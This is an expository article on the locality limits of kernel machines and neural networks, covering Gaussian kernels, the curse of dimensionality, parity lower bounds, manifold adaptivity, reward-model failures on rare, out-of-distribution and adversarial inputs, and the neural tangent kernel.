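# Locality limits of kernel and neural classifiers on rare and out-of-distribution inputs

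## Kernels, local learning and three kinds of unfamiliar input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule for doing this from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct categories, called labels. The rule is meant to work on inputs outside that set too, and it often does, but classifiers also make odd mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. One old explanation is that their predictions are local, meaning that the output at a point depends mainly on the training examples near it, so the classifier has little basis for a prediction where there are no examples nearby. Does locality explain these mistakes, or do classifiers fail on different kinds of unfamiliar input for different reasons?

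Locality has an exact meaning for kernel machines but a much looser one for the neural networks that have largely replaced them, so kernel machines are the easier place to start.

### From nearest neighbours to kernel machines

The simplest local method is nearest neighbours. It represents each photograph as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. To classify a new photograph, it finds the k closest training points and takes their majority label.

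The prediction then depends on how distance is measured. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) gives the example of a capital U, which shares more pixels with a capital O in the same position than with a copy of itself shifted a few pixels to the side. If the training set contains one U, and an O at the new position, a classifier that relies on pixel distance labels the shifted U as an O.

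A kernel machine replaces the hard cut-off at k neighbours with a graded score. A kernel is a function K(x, x') that scores how similar two inputs are, and the machine computes

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the sum runs over the training inputs x₁ to xₙ, each αᵢ is a weight that the training algorithm sets using the labels, and b is an optional constant called the bias. With two categories, the sign of f(x) gives the predicted category. The support vector machine, one of the most studied classifiers of the early 2000s, has this form. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) points out that nearest neighbours does too. In that case, each αᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), and K is 1/k for the k training points nearest to x and 0 for the rest.

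The most common kernel is the Gaussian,

K(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the two inputs and σ is the width. (Some texts leave out the 2, which only rescales σ.) The kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide. It drops to 0.61 at a distance of one width, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, and at five widths it is about 0.000004.

For example, a classifier might take only an animal's snout length as input and have three training points: cats at 1 cm and 2 cm, and a dog at 4 cm. Each cat has weight +1 and the dog has weight −1, so a positive score means "cat". We set b = 0.1 and σ = 1.

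| New snout | Kernel value with cat at 1 cm | Kernel value with cat at 2 cm | Kernel value with dog at 4 cm | f(x) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 1.82 | cat |
| 3.5 cm | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.88 | −0.41 | dog |
| 9 cm | ~0 | ~0 | 0.000004 | 0.10 | cat |

The first two answers are sensible, but the third is not. An animal with a 9 cm snout is surely a dog, and the nearest training example is also a dog. However, that example is five kernel widths away and contributes almost nothing to the output, so the bias term determines the answer.

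Widening the kernel to σ = 3 with the same weights gives the 9 cm animal a score of −0.06, so it is classified as a dog. But the 3.5 cm animal, half a centimetre from the training dog, now scores +0.70 and is classified as a cat, because the two cats together outweigh the dog even there. A training algorithm would partly correct this by raising the dog's weight, but a trade-off would remain. A narrow kernel can follow fine detail, but its scores fall to nearly zero a short way from the data, and widening it to reach further blurs that detail.

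Bengio and colleagues call a kernel local if its value approaches a constant as the new input moves away from the training input. For the Gaussian kernel, that constant is zero. The final sum is local once the weights αᵢ are fixed, but Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that the weights themselves can depend on the whole training set, because the training algorithm sets them jointly. A distant example can therefore influence a prediction by changing the weights of nearby examples.

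### The smoothness prior

No learning algorithm does well on every possible problem, so each one has to favour some functions over others before any data arrives. This preference is usually called a prior. Local kernels use the smoothness prior, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs (if x ≈ x', then f(x) ≈ f(x')).

The assumption that nearby inputs share a label is reasonable for snouts but fails badly for parity, the function that determines whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so all the closest neighbours of any string have the opposite label. Parity is the standard example of a highly varying function, one whose value changes many times across the region of interest, even if it has a short description. The number of examples a Gaussian kernel machine needs to represent parity grows exponentially with the number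 of bits.

Whether parity is hard to learn depends on the learner's prior. As a thought experiment, Bengio and LeCun imagine an algorithm that prefers functions with short C programs. Parity takes only a line or two of C, so this algorithm would need few examples to learn it. A function that varies a lot needs a lot of data under the smoothness prior, but can need little under another.

### Local kernels, fixed kernels and local filters

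Three ideas that sound alike are easy to run together, and the arguments about neural networks depend on keeping them apart.

A local kernel is one whose value falls towards zero as the two inputs get further apart. A fixed kernel is one that somebody chooses before seeing the labels. The linear kernel, which multiplies two inputs number by number and adds up the products, is fixed but not local, because its value grows as one input moves further out in the direction of the other. Polynomial kernels are not local either, and according to Bengio and LeCun they tend to overshoot grossly outside the range of the data. An algorithm could also use the labels to learn a good distance measure and then apply a Gaussian to it, which gives a local kernel that isn't fixed. A proof about fixed kernels therefore doesn't necessarily prove anything about locality.

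The third idea comes from convolutional networks, a type of neural network for images. These contain filters, small grids of weights that detect one pattern, such as an edge or a corner, at every position in the picture. The filters are local in the image plane because each one covers only a small patch at a time. Bengio and LeCun stress that this differs from locality in the space of inputs. For example, the output of a 5 × 5 filter at one position in a million-pixel image depends on only 25 pixels, so it is the same for any two images that agree on that patch, however much they differ elsewhere. A Gaussian kernel compares all million pixels with its template and responds only when the whole image is close to it.

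Suppose two small patterns can each appear independently at any of 1,000 positions. A machine that matches whole-image templates needs one template for every combination of positions, or a million in total. Filters need one detector per pattern per position, or 2,000 in total, and they also work on cluttered backgrounds that would make the template match fail.

### Neural networks and reward models

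A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

Gradient descent sets the weights. It starts them at random values and calculates whether a tiny increase in each one would raise or lower the error on the training examples. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

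Training a kernel machine with a fixed kernel changes only the αᵢ and b. The notion of similarity stays as it was. Training a network also changes the early layers, and with them which inputs produce similar internal values. This is feature learning, and it is the main reason to doubt that results about kernels carry over. (In a certain limit of very wide layers the similarity stays constant after all, and the network behaves as a kernel machine with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel.)

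A reward model is a neural network that scores text. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and gradient descent adjusts the network until the response they preferred tends to get the higher score. Developers then train a second model, typically the language model behind a chatbot, to produce responses that score well. Past some point, higher scores come with worse responses, which is known as overoptimisation. A reward model outputs a number, not a category, but predicting which of two responses a person would prefer is a classification problem, and the same worries apply.

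### Rare, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

Classical guarantees in learning theory assume that training and later inputs come from the same probability distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) likens this to an exam that contains only the types of problem covered in class. A cat-and-dog classifier and a reward model for a chatbot can illustrate the different ways unfamiliar inputs test this assumption.

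A rare input is of a kind that seldom appears in the training distribution. For the image classifier, it might be a hairless Sphynx cat. For the reward model, it might be a question in Welsh, if only a handful of the human comparisons were in that language. The guarantees do hold here, but they concern average error. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a Sphynx, a classifier that gets every Sphynx wrong and everything else right is 99.99% accurate. Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, similarly points out that ordinary testing can miss extremely rare but serious mistakes.

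An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives an example in which the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. A photograph where that pixel is blue is then OOD, and the guarantees don't cover it. Whether the classifier labels it correctly depends on which hypotheses its learning algorithm favours by default. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes two ways for an input to leave the training distribution. A new feature can appear, as with the blue pixel, or features that used to occur together can stop doing so, as when all the training cats were indoors and a new one is on a lawn. For the reward model, a long computer program could be OOD if people had compared only short conversational answers.

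An adversarial input is found by searching for errors in one particular model. For images, the search can use the same mathematics as training, but it adjusts the pixels while the weights stay fixed. Given a photograph of a cat, it calculates how each pixel affects the "dog" score and changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises it. The model can then classify the photograph as a dog even though it looks unchanged to a person. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so for a reward model the search has to run over whole words or responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that searches for low-quality responses to which the reward model gives a high score.

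These categories overlap, because "rare" and "OOD" describe where an input comes from, while "adversarial" describes how somebody found it. Adv-RM looks for responses that are both OOD and bad, and Krueger treats adversarial examples as one sort of OOD failure. Rare inputs can also be hard to distinguish from OOD ones. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a Sphynx and the training set has 10,000 photographs, it most likely contains none, and no algorithm could tell from that training set alone whether Sphynxes are rare or never appear.

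### The common-cause claim

The common-cause claim, that failures on rare, OOD and adversarial inputs all follow from locality, seems to have no single author. The closest version comes from François Chollet, the creator of the Keras library. He wrote in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that deep networks achieve only "local generalization", meaning that their outputs stop making sense once inputs differ even slightly from the training data. In a later edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls sensitivity to adversarial examples a closely related problem and says both arise because deep learning fits a curve to data. His 2017 post also said that deep learning could not write a codebase from a product description. That now looks wrong, but the idea of local generalization does not depend on it. Chollet has in mind interpolation on a surface that the network has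 learned, which isn't the same as closeness in pixels, and he does not derive his view from kernels.

What should we expect to see if the claim is true?

For rare inputs, the error should depend on how many training examples lie nearby. Extra photographs of Sphynx cats should help with Sphynx cats but do very little for other rare inputs, such as shaved dogs. More ordinary data should also barely help with rare inputs.

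How well a classifier with a local kernel handles an OOD input should depend on the input's distance from the training data, not on the change of distribution itself. Far from the data, the classifier falls back on its bias or, if the constant terms cancel, on the label of the nearest training example, as Bengio and colleagues show. The photograph with the blue corner should cause no trouble, because it differs from a familiar photograph in one pixel. Reward models provide a sharper test. A local kernel's score returns to a constant far from the training examples, so a search for very high scores should not favor inputs in that region.

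Adversarial images are the awkward case because they lie extremely close to images that the classifier gets right, and under the smoothness prior, close inputs should have similar outputs. In the snout example, moving from 1.5 cm to 1.6 cm changes the score from 1.82 to 1.80. So the claim must mean that adversarial images are far away by some measure other than pixel distance, perhaps in the network's internal features, or that the small change pushes the image off the surface on which natural photographs lie.

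That move is legitimate, but it requires specifying the measure of distance before looking at the errors. Otherwise "far from the training data" just means "where the classifier failed", and the claim can never be wrong. Collecting more failures won't settle it either. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which also searches for inputs that reward models misjudge, states that its method finds examples of failure, not the reasons for them.

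## How many examples a local kernel needs

A Gaussian kernel machine can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough training examples. Its weakness is the number of examples it needs, which grows with the number of dimensions the data fill and with how often the function changes as the input moves.

### The curse of dimensionality

Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1961 for a problem in control theory, and statisticians took it over for methods that average nearby examples. Suppose such a method estimates a smoothly varying quantity from n training examples, using a kernel of width σ. For a wide class of these methods the expected squared error, leaving aside noise that no method could remove, is

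C₁/(nσᵈ) + C₂σ⁴

where d is the number of dimensions and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is variance, the error that comes from averaging too few noisy examples. A region of width σ has a volume proportional to σᵈ, so it holds roughly nσᵈ examples, and the variance of an average falls in proportion to their number. The second term is squared bias. Averaging over a region flattens any curve in the function by an amount proportional to σ², and squaring that gives σ⁴.

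A wider kernel lowers the variance and raises the bias. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to σ to zero gives a best width proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), at which the error is proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)). The error therefore shrinks as n^(−4/5) in one dimension but only as n^(−1/6) in twenty. If n₁ examples reach a given error in one dimension, reaching the same error in d dimensions takes on the order of n₁^((4+d)/5) examples.

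| Dimensions | Examples for the error that 100 give in one dimension | Side of a cube that holds 1% of evenly spread data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 4 billion | 0.79 |

The last column shows why, giving the side as a fraction of the full range of each measurement. In twenty dimensions, a cube that captures 1% of the data has to span 79% of the range of every measurement, so the examples inside it are hardly nearby. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do no better. The leading term of their excess error falls as n^(−2/d), so halving that term in twenty dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples.

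Any method that makes only weak assumptions about the target is subject to the same limit. Kpotufe (2011) recalls in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* that for any such method, there is some distribution in D dimensions on which the error falls no faster than n^(−1/O(D)). A neural network would do just as badly if we could assume only that the target is smooth. To show that locality in particular is the problem, we need functions that are hard to learn with a local method but easy with some other method.

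### Counting sign changes

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux looked for such functions in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005). They started from a theorem that Schmitt proved in 2002. For functions of one variable, a Gaussian machine has at most 2k zeros if its k centres (training inputs whose weight αᵢ is not zero) all have the same width. For example, a single bump with a negative bias makes two zeros, because the curve starts below zero, rises through it and falls back. Each further bump can add at most two more.

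The result extends to any number of dimensions because a Gaussian restricted to a straight line is still a Gaussian. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from a point on the line to a centre is the sum of a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. The second part is the same for every point on the line, so it only rescales the centre's weight. A machine with k centres therefore changes sign at most 2k times along any line, even for million-pixel images. If some line must cross the decision boundary, the surface where f(x) = 0, at least 2k times, the machine needs at least k centres and so at least k training examples.

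In their longer technical report, Bengio and colleagues draw a boundary shaped like a sine wave that a straight line crosses 19 times. A Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 10 Gaussians to reproduce it, whereas a method that exploited the wave's regularity would only have to find its height, frequency and phase. They note that if most of the data lie far from the wave, a straight boundary through the middle classifies nearly everything correctly, and two Gaussians are enough to produce that boundary. The number of Gaussians needed therefore depends on how many crossings the classifier has to get right to reach the required accuracy.

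Ten examples for 19 crossings is a modest requirement. The number grows only in proportion to the crossings, and any method that doesn't assume a regular pattern needs some evidence of each bend. The requirement becomes severe when the number of variations grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does for parity.

### Why parity needs half the cube

The strings of d bits are the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube. A corner is labelled +1 if its number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Counting crossings along a straight line gives no useful bound here, because a line passes through at most two corners. Bengio and colleagues instead prove separately that a Gaussian kernel machine with its centres on the corners and one common width needs at least 2^(d−1) centres, half the number of corners, to label every corner correctly. That is 524,288 centres for 20 bits and about 537 million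 for 30.

We can do the two-bit case by hand. With the kernel exp(−‖u−v‖²/2σ²) and σ = 1, the kernel value is 1 for two identical strings, 0.6065 for strings that differ in one bit and 0.3679 for strings that differ in both. Put a weight of 1 on 00 and on 11, and set the bias to −1.29:

f(00) = f(11) = 1 + 0.3679 − 1.29 ≈ +0.078

f(01) = f(10) = 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 1.29 ≈ −0.077

All four signs are correct, though only by small margins, and the machine uses 2 = 2^(2−1) centres. One centre would not be enough, because the scores would then steadily rise or fall as more bits differ from that centre, while the label switches and then switches back.

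The general proof first shows that, without a bias, every corner must have a non-zero weight with the same sign as its label. The kernel value for two corners that differ in one bit is γ = exp(−1/2σ²), which lies between 0 and 1.

1. With one bit there are two corners, 0 (label +1) and 1 (label −1), with weights α₀ and α₁. The right answers require α₀ + γα₁ > 0 and α₁ + γα₀ < 0. Because γ is less than 1, both inequalities can hold only if α₀ is positive and α₁ is negative.
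2. Now suppose that the claim holds for d − 1 bits, and split the d-bit cube into the face where the last bit is 0 and the face where it is 1. Each corner has a twin on the opposite face that differs from it only in the last bit.
3. For any input on the 0 face, the squared distance to a centre on the 1 face is exactly 1 more than the squared distance to that centre's twin, so its kernel value is γ times as large. On the 0 face, the machine therefore computes the same thing as a (d − 1)-bit machine with the weight α₀ + γα₁ at each corner, where α₀ is the corner's own weight and α₁ is its twin's. This smaller machine solves parity for d − 1 bits. By the supposition, each combined weight has the sign of its label.
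4. The same reasoning on the 1 face, where all the labels are reversed, shows that α₁ + γα₀ has the opposite sign. So each pair of twins satisfies the inequalities of step 1, or their mirror image. Both weights must be non-zero, and each has the sign of its own label.

Adding a bias can halve the number of centres needed but can't reduce it further. Every corner of a cube has the same set of distances to the other corners, so putting an equal weight on all of them produces the same sum at each corner, just as a bias does. In the two-bit example, the bias of −1.29 is equivalent to an extra weight of −0.5 per corner, which turns the weights of 1 and 0 into +0.5 on the even corners and −0.5 on the odd ones. If some even corner and some odd corner both had no centre, each would have only the same extra weight, but the proof requires the total weight to be positive at the even corner and negative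 at the odd one. So either all the even corners or all the odd ones must have centres, which requires at least 2^(d−1) centres.

### What the parity theorem leaves open

Parity needs exponentially many Gaussians only if their centres must lie on the cube's corners. Bengio and colleagues show that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if the centres can be anywhere. The centres are placed at equal steps along the cube's main diagonal, from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. For a string with i ones, the nearest point on the diagonal is centre i, counting from 0. If the Gaussians are narrow enough, the sum at that centre has the same sign as the centre's weight, and by the Pythagoras argument the sum at the string has that sign too. For 30 bits, this takes 31 Gaussians instead of 537 million.

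A kernel machine can't use this solution, because its centres are training inputs and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is not a bit string. A network that adjusts the positions of its Gaussians during training could in principle find it. The kernel machine therefore needs so many examples because its Gaussians must be centred on training inputs, not because of their shape.

The theorem also doesn't cover machines that use a different width for each centre or another type of kernel, though separate lower bounds exist for fixed kernels in general, local or not. The proof assumes the machine is right at every corner, so it doesn't establish how many examples a machine would need to be right on, say, 90% of strings.

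Bengio and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits and tested it on 20,000 others. It was wrong 90% of the time, far worse than guessing. The kernel was so narrow that a training string one bit away counted about 55 times as much as one two bits away, so the machine behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Slightly under 90% of the test strings had a training string one bit away, and strings that differ by one bit always have opposite labels.

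Reversing the machine's answers would work here only because 4,000 strings cover 15 bits densely enough that most test strings differ by one bit from some training string, which therefore has the opposite parity. With 30 bits and the same amount of data, almost no test string would have such a neighbour. The error on new strings was 50% or more in all the parity experiments.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that parity is too artificial to matter by noting that it extends to a smooth function on the whole cube that depends only on the sum of the inputs. This answers the complaint that parity is discrete, but it doesn't show that tasks such as recognising cats require functions that vary nearly as much.

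### Other local learners

Unlabelled data might seem a cheap way round the problem. Label propagation is a method that uses it: it joins nearby examples into a graph, most of them unlabelled, and spreads the few known labels along the connections. It chooses a score ŷᵢ for each example so as to minimise

Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + (μ/2) Σ Wᵢⱼ(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² + με Σ ŷᵢ²

The first sum runs over the labelled examples and penalises scores that differ from their labels yᵢ. The second penalises differences between the scores of connected examples, where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, and the third penalises large scores. The constants μ and ε set the weights of these penalties.

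Bengio and colleagues prove that the method's output has no more regions of constant label than there are labelled examples. If a positive region contained no labelled example, all the neighbours just outside it would have negative scores. Setting every score inside the region to zero would then shrink the differences across its border, remove the differences within it and contradict no known label. This would lower the total difference between neighbours' scores, which is impossible because the method had already minimised it. If the true categories alternate in 50 stripes, the method therefore needs at least 50 labelled examples, however many unlabelled ones it has. The proof covers only graphs that connect near neighbours. Bengio and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for a Gaussian kernel, which connects every pair of points at least weakly.

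The technical report then tries to generalise from counting centres to the shape of the boundary. The slope of a Gaussian machine at x is

∂f/∂x = −Σ (αᵢ/σ²) K(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

so each training example contributes an arrow along the line between itself and x. For equal weights, the arrow is longest for an example one width away, and at three widths it is already only about a twentieth as long. Provided that the weights αᵢ have an upper limit, as they do in the usual support vector machine, a handful of near neighbours determines which way the boundary faces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of data that vary in about 100 independent directions near x, with 5 neighbours close enough to count. The slope can then only be a combination of 5 arrows, although the right answer could point anywhere in a 100-dimensional space. The same constraint applies to algorithms that try to recover the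 surface on which the data lie, since they estimate its orientation from the same kind of arrows.

Widening the kernel brings in more neighbours, but it also flattens the boundary. When the width is several times the diameter of the data and the weights sum to zero, the boundary is almost flat. Each neighbourhood can therefore contain only a simple piece of the boundary, and the authors conjecture that the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Covering a d-dimensional region of radius R takes at least (R/r)ᵈ pieces of radius r, which is 10 billion if R/r and d are both 10. This argument is informal and weaker than the parity theorem, but it would apply to many more kernels.

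Decision trees have the same difficulty, even though they don't rely on closeness in space. A tree tests single inputs, such as whether bit 3 is a one, until it reaches a leaf, where it predicts the average or majority label of the training examples in that leaf. A leaf can be a huge region, so its examples may be far from the new input, but a leaf with no training examples has no labels to base a prediction on. If a tree skips even one bit of a parity problem on the way to a leaf, half of the strings in that leaf are even and half are odd, so a tree that solves the problem needs a leaf for each of the 2^d d-bit strings. Bengio, Delalleau and Clarence Simard made the general argument in *Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations* (2010).

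Tan et al. (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale on Fitting Decision Trees to Data from Additive Models*, found a similar weakness on much simpler functions, which add up the separate effects of a few inputs. Trees do much worse on these functions than the best possible method. If a house price is the sum of an effect of floor area and an effect of location, for example, a tree that has split the houses by location must learn the effect of floor area separately in every branch. Tan et al. trace the poor performance to averaging within single leaves, not to greedy selection of splits.

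### When the data lie on a low-dimensional surface

The main reply to this argument is that real data don't fill the space they are in. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one cat turning its head differ in only a few independent ways, so they lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. On a smooth manifold, distances between close neighbours are almost the same as in a flat space of the manifold's dimension. Bengio and colleagues themselves accept that this dimension is the one that matters for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

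Kpotufe proved it for k nearest neighbours when the method predicts a number. He defines dimension by how quickly data thin out around a point: if halving the radius of a small ball divides the share of data inside it by about 2^d, the local dimension is d. Let λ be the steepest slope of the target function. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared error is then at most

1/k + λ²(k/n)^(2/d)

where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. A good choice of k balances the two and gives an error of about n^(−2/(2+d)). The number of raw inputs doesn't appear in the exponent. With a local dimension of 5, halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples, whereas if the data filled a space of 1,000 pixels it would take 2^501 times as many.

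The method doesn't need to know d in advance. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) notes that the procedure never estimates it, because the distance to the k-th neighbour is automatically smaller where the dimension is low. Kpotufe also gives a rule for choosing k separately at each point from the distances to its neighbours.

Gaussian kernels have the same property. Hamm and Steinwart (2020), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, proved it for ordinary support vector machines using the data's box-counting dimension, which measures how fast the number of small boxes needed to cover the data grows as the boxes shrink. The data need not lie on a smooth surface, and the kernel width can be chosen by testing several on held-out examples. Hamm and Steinwart (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Adaptive Partitioning for Kernel Methods*, divided the input space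 into cells, trained a separate machine in each, and proved an error rate of n^(−2α/(2α+ϱ)), where α measures the smoothness of the target and ϱ is a fractal dimension closely related to the box-counting dimension.

However, that rate includes a factor of (log n)^(D+1), where D is the number of raw inputs. For a million examples with 1,000 inputs each, the factor has more than 1,000 digits. The power of n eventually outgrows it, but the rate guarantees nothing useful at any realistic sample size, so Hamm and Steinwart's experiments are better evidence. The experiments used 64 datasets from a public repository, with up to 50 columns added to each. Each new column was the sine of a random combination of the original ones, and a random rotation then mixed all the columns together. On a clear majority of the datasets, the test error stayed about the same as on the original data. On several it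 rose moderately and then levelled off, and on a few, including one about chess, it grew a lot.

So redundant dimensions usually do little harm to a Gaussian machine. But the original columns fixed how many dimensions mattered, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that number is small for natural images.

Low dimension is also only half of what a local method needs. Kpotufe proves a lower bound as well. For any method whatever, the worst-case squared error over functions with slope up to λ is at least a constant times

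λ^(2d/(2+d)) n^(−2/(2+d))

To hold this steady as the target's steepness λ increases, n must grow in proportion to λᵈ. On a five-dimensional manifold, a target ten times as steep requires 100,000 times as many examples. The number of boundary pieces, (R/r)ᵈ, has the same form. Low-dimensional data reduce the exponent d but do not change the base.

The bit strings 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, and the corresponding series for longer strings, lie along a single path, so data restricted to them are in effect one-dimensional. With d bits, there are only d + 1 strings to learn instead of 2^d. But the parity label still flips at every step, so if one string is missing from the training set, both of its neighbours on the path have the opposite label, which favours the wrong prediction.

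Sharp bends in the manifold can also mean that a guarantee for k-NN regression holds only when n is very large. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a rate that depends on the manifold's dimension, but only if k is a small enough fraction of n. For sharply curved manifolds, the largest permitted fraction is proportional to (τ/4d)ᵈ, where a smaller τ allows tighter bends.

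Bengio and LeCun argue that even a simple change to an image can trace a path through pixel space that twists constantly. As a letter W slides sideways across a picture, for example, a pixel in its lower half goes from white to black and back four times, even though sliding is a single degree of freedom. Shifting, scaling, rotating and slanting a letter together give six degrees of freedom, and the number of templates needed to cover all these versions can grow exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom.

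Local methods do well when a few factors account for the data and the target changes little over long ranges of each factor. Many tables of measurements seem to be like this. But the argument that data lie near a low-dimensional manifold doesn't favour kernels over neural networks, because *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* reports that some network constructions already have error rates that depend on the manifold's dimension in the same way.

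### Functions with short descriptions

Kpotufe's lower bound applies to every learning method, but it concerns the worst function of a given steepness, so it doesn't rule out learning particular highly varying functions without detailed knowledge of the task. Parity and the sine wave are particular functions with very short definitions, and Bengio and colleagues base their final argument on this. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A program for sin(x) stays the same length however many waves the range of x covers, while the number of Gaussians needed to reproduce them keeps growing.

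A standard counting argument puts a figure on what the thought experiment about short C programs would save. Parity fits into about 25 characters of C, or 200 bits, and there are fewer than 2^201 programs of up to that length. Suppose a learner picks any program from this list that agrees with all its training examples. A program that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 99% chance of surviving each random example, so after n examples the chance that any such program is left is below 2^201 × 0.99ⁿ. About 14,400 examples bring this under 1%. That figure is the same for 30 bits as for 60, whereas the Gaussian machine needs twice as many centres for each extra bit. (The comparison is loose, because the parity theorem demands the right answer on every string and not on 99% of them.)

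Nobody could run this learner, because it would have to search about 2^200 programs. Bengio and colleagues use it only to show that a suitable broad preference can replace detailed knowledge of the task. Bengio and LeCun suggest a preference for functions built from several levels of simpler ones, and argue that it gives deep networks the potential to generalise beyond the nearest training examples. In 2007 this was still largely a hope, because researchers had trouble training networks with more than two or three layers.

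## When a neural network behaves as a kernel machine

The limitations of kernel machines apply to a neural network only if training turns it into a kernel machine and the theorems cover the resulting kernel. Both conditions hold in one idealised limit. It is less clear whether the limitations apply to ordinary networks, because a formula published in 2020 expresses them in the form of a kernel machine, but with a kernel that depends partly on the training labels.

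### The effect of one gradient step

Suppose a network trains on a single example xᵢ with label yᵢ. How does this change its output at some other input x?

Write f(x) for the output at x and ∇f(x) for the parameter gradient there, a list with one entry per weight that records how fast the output at x rises as that weight increases. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

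−η (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

For a small step, the output at x then changes by approximately

−η (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

The last factor is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ). If the output at xᵢ is 0.5 too low and η is 0.1, the output at x changes by 0.05 × K(x, xᵢ). The output rises by 0.1 where K(x, xᵢ) is 2, stays the same where it is 0, and falls by 0.05 where it is −1.

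For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the NTK is the linear kernel and does not depend on the weights. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient depends on the weights, so the kernel generally changes as they change.

### The infinite-width limit

Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK in 2018 and found that it can stay constant throughout training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that this happens if every layer is infinitely wide and the weights have a particular scaling. Roughly, the output of a very wide network sums so many small contributions that a tiny change in each weight is enough to fit the data, and these changes barely alter the gradients. The randomness of the starting weights also averages out, so the architecture alone determines the kernel.

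With a constant kernel, training on squared error becomes kernel regression. If it continues until the network fits every training example, the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with α = **K**⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀ is the output at the random starting weights and **K** is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. The inverse exists as long as no training gradient is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, some movement of the weights can correct any pattern of errors on the training set. For a two-layer ReLU network, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) states that the gap between the network and its kernel counterpart shrinks to zero at all inputs together as the width grows.

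Bounds for fixed kernels therefore apply to networks in this limit, but bounds for local kernels may not, because an NTK can be non-local. For example, the NTK of a linear model is the linear kernel, which is not local.

### How far real networks depart from their NTK

The equivalence requires the network's width to be far greater than the number of training examples, but in practice the number of examples is almost always greater than the width. To measure how much this matters, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network with two kernel machines at telling dogs from horses in small synthetic images. One kernel machine used the NTK at the network's random starting weights, and the other used the infinite-width NTK. They trained all three with the same procedure, and the test error of each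 fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training images.

| Learner | β | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK at starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times |

Because the exponents differ, the network's advantage grows with the amount of data. The difference persisted when the learning rate or width changed, and networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The error was lowest when the network was too narrow to behave like its kernel.

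Vyas and colleagues found similar effects when classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, but they don't claim that the effects occur with every dataset and architecture. However, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) cites a 2020 comparison in which NTKs often beat finite-width networks, though conventional convolutional networks usually beat the NTKs.

A likely reason for the gap is that a real network's kernel changes during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer convolutional network on two standard sets of small photographs. At various points in training, they froze the kernel and continued training with it fixed. Within three or four passes through the data, the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. A kernel frozen between 15% and 45% of the way through training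 did as well as the full network. So a kernel machine can match the network, but only with a kernel that the network has already learned from the labels.

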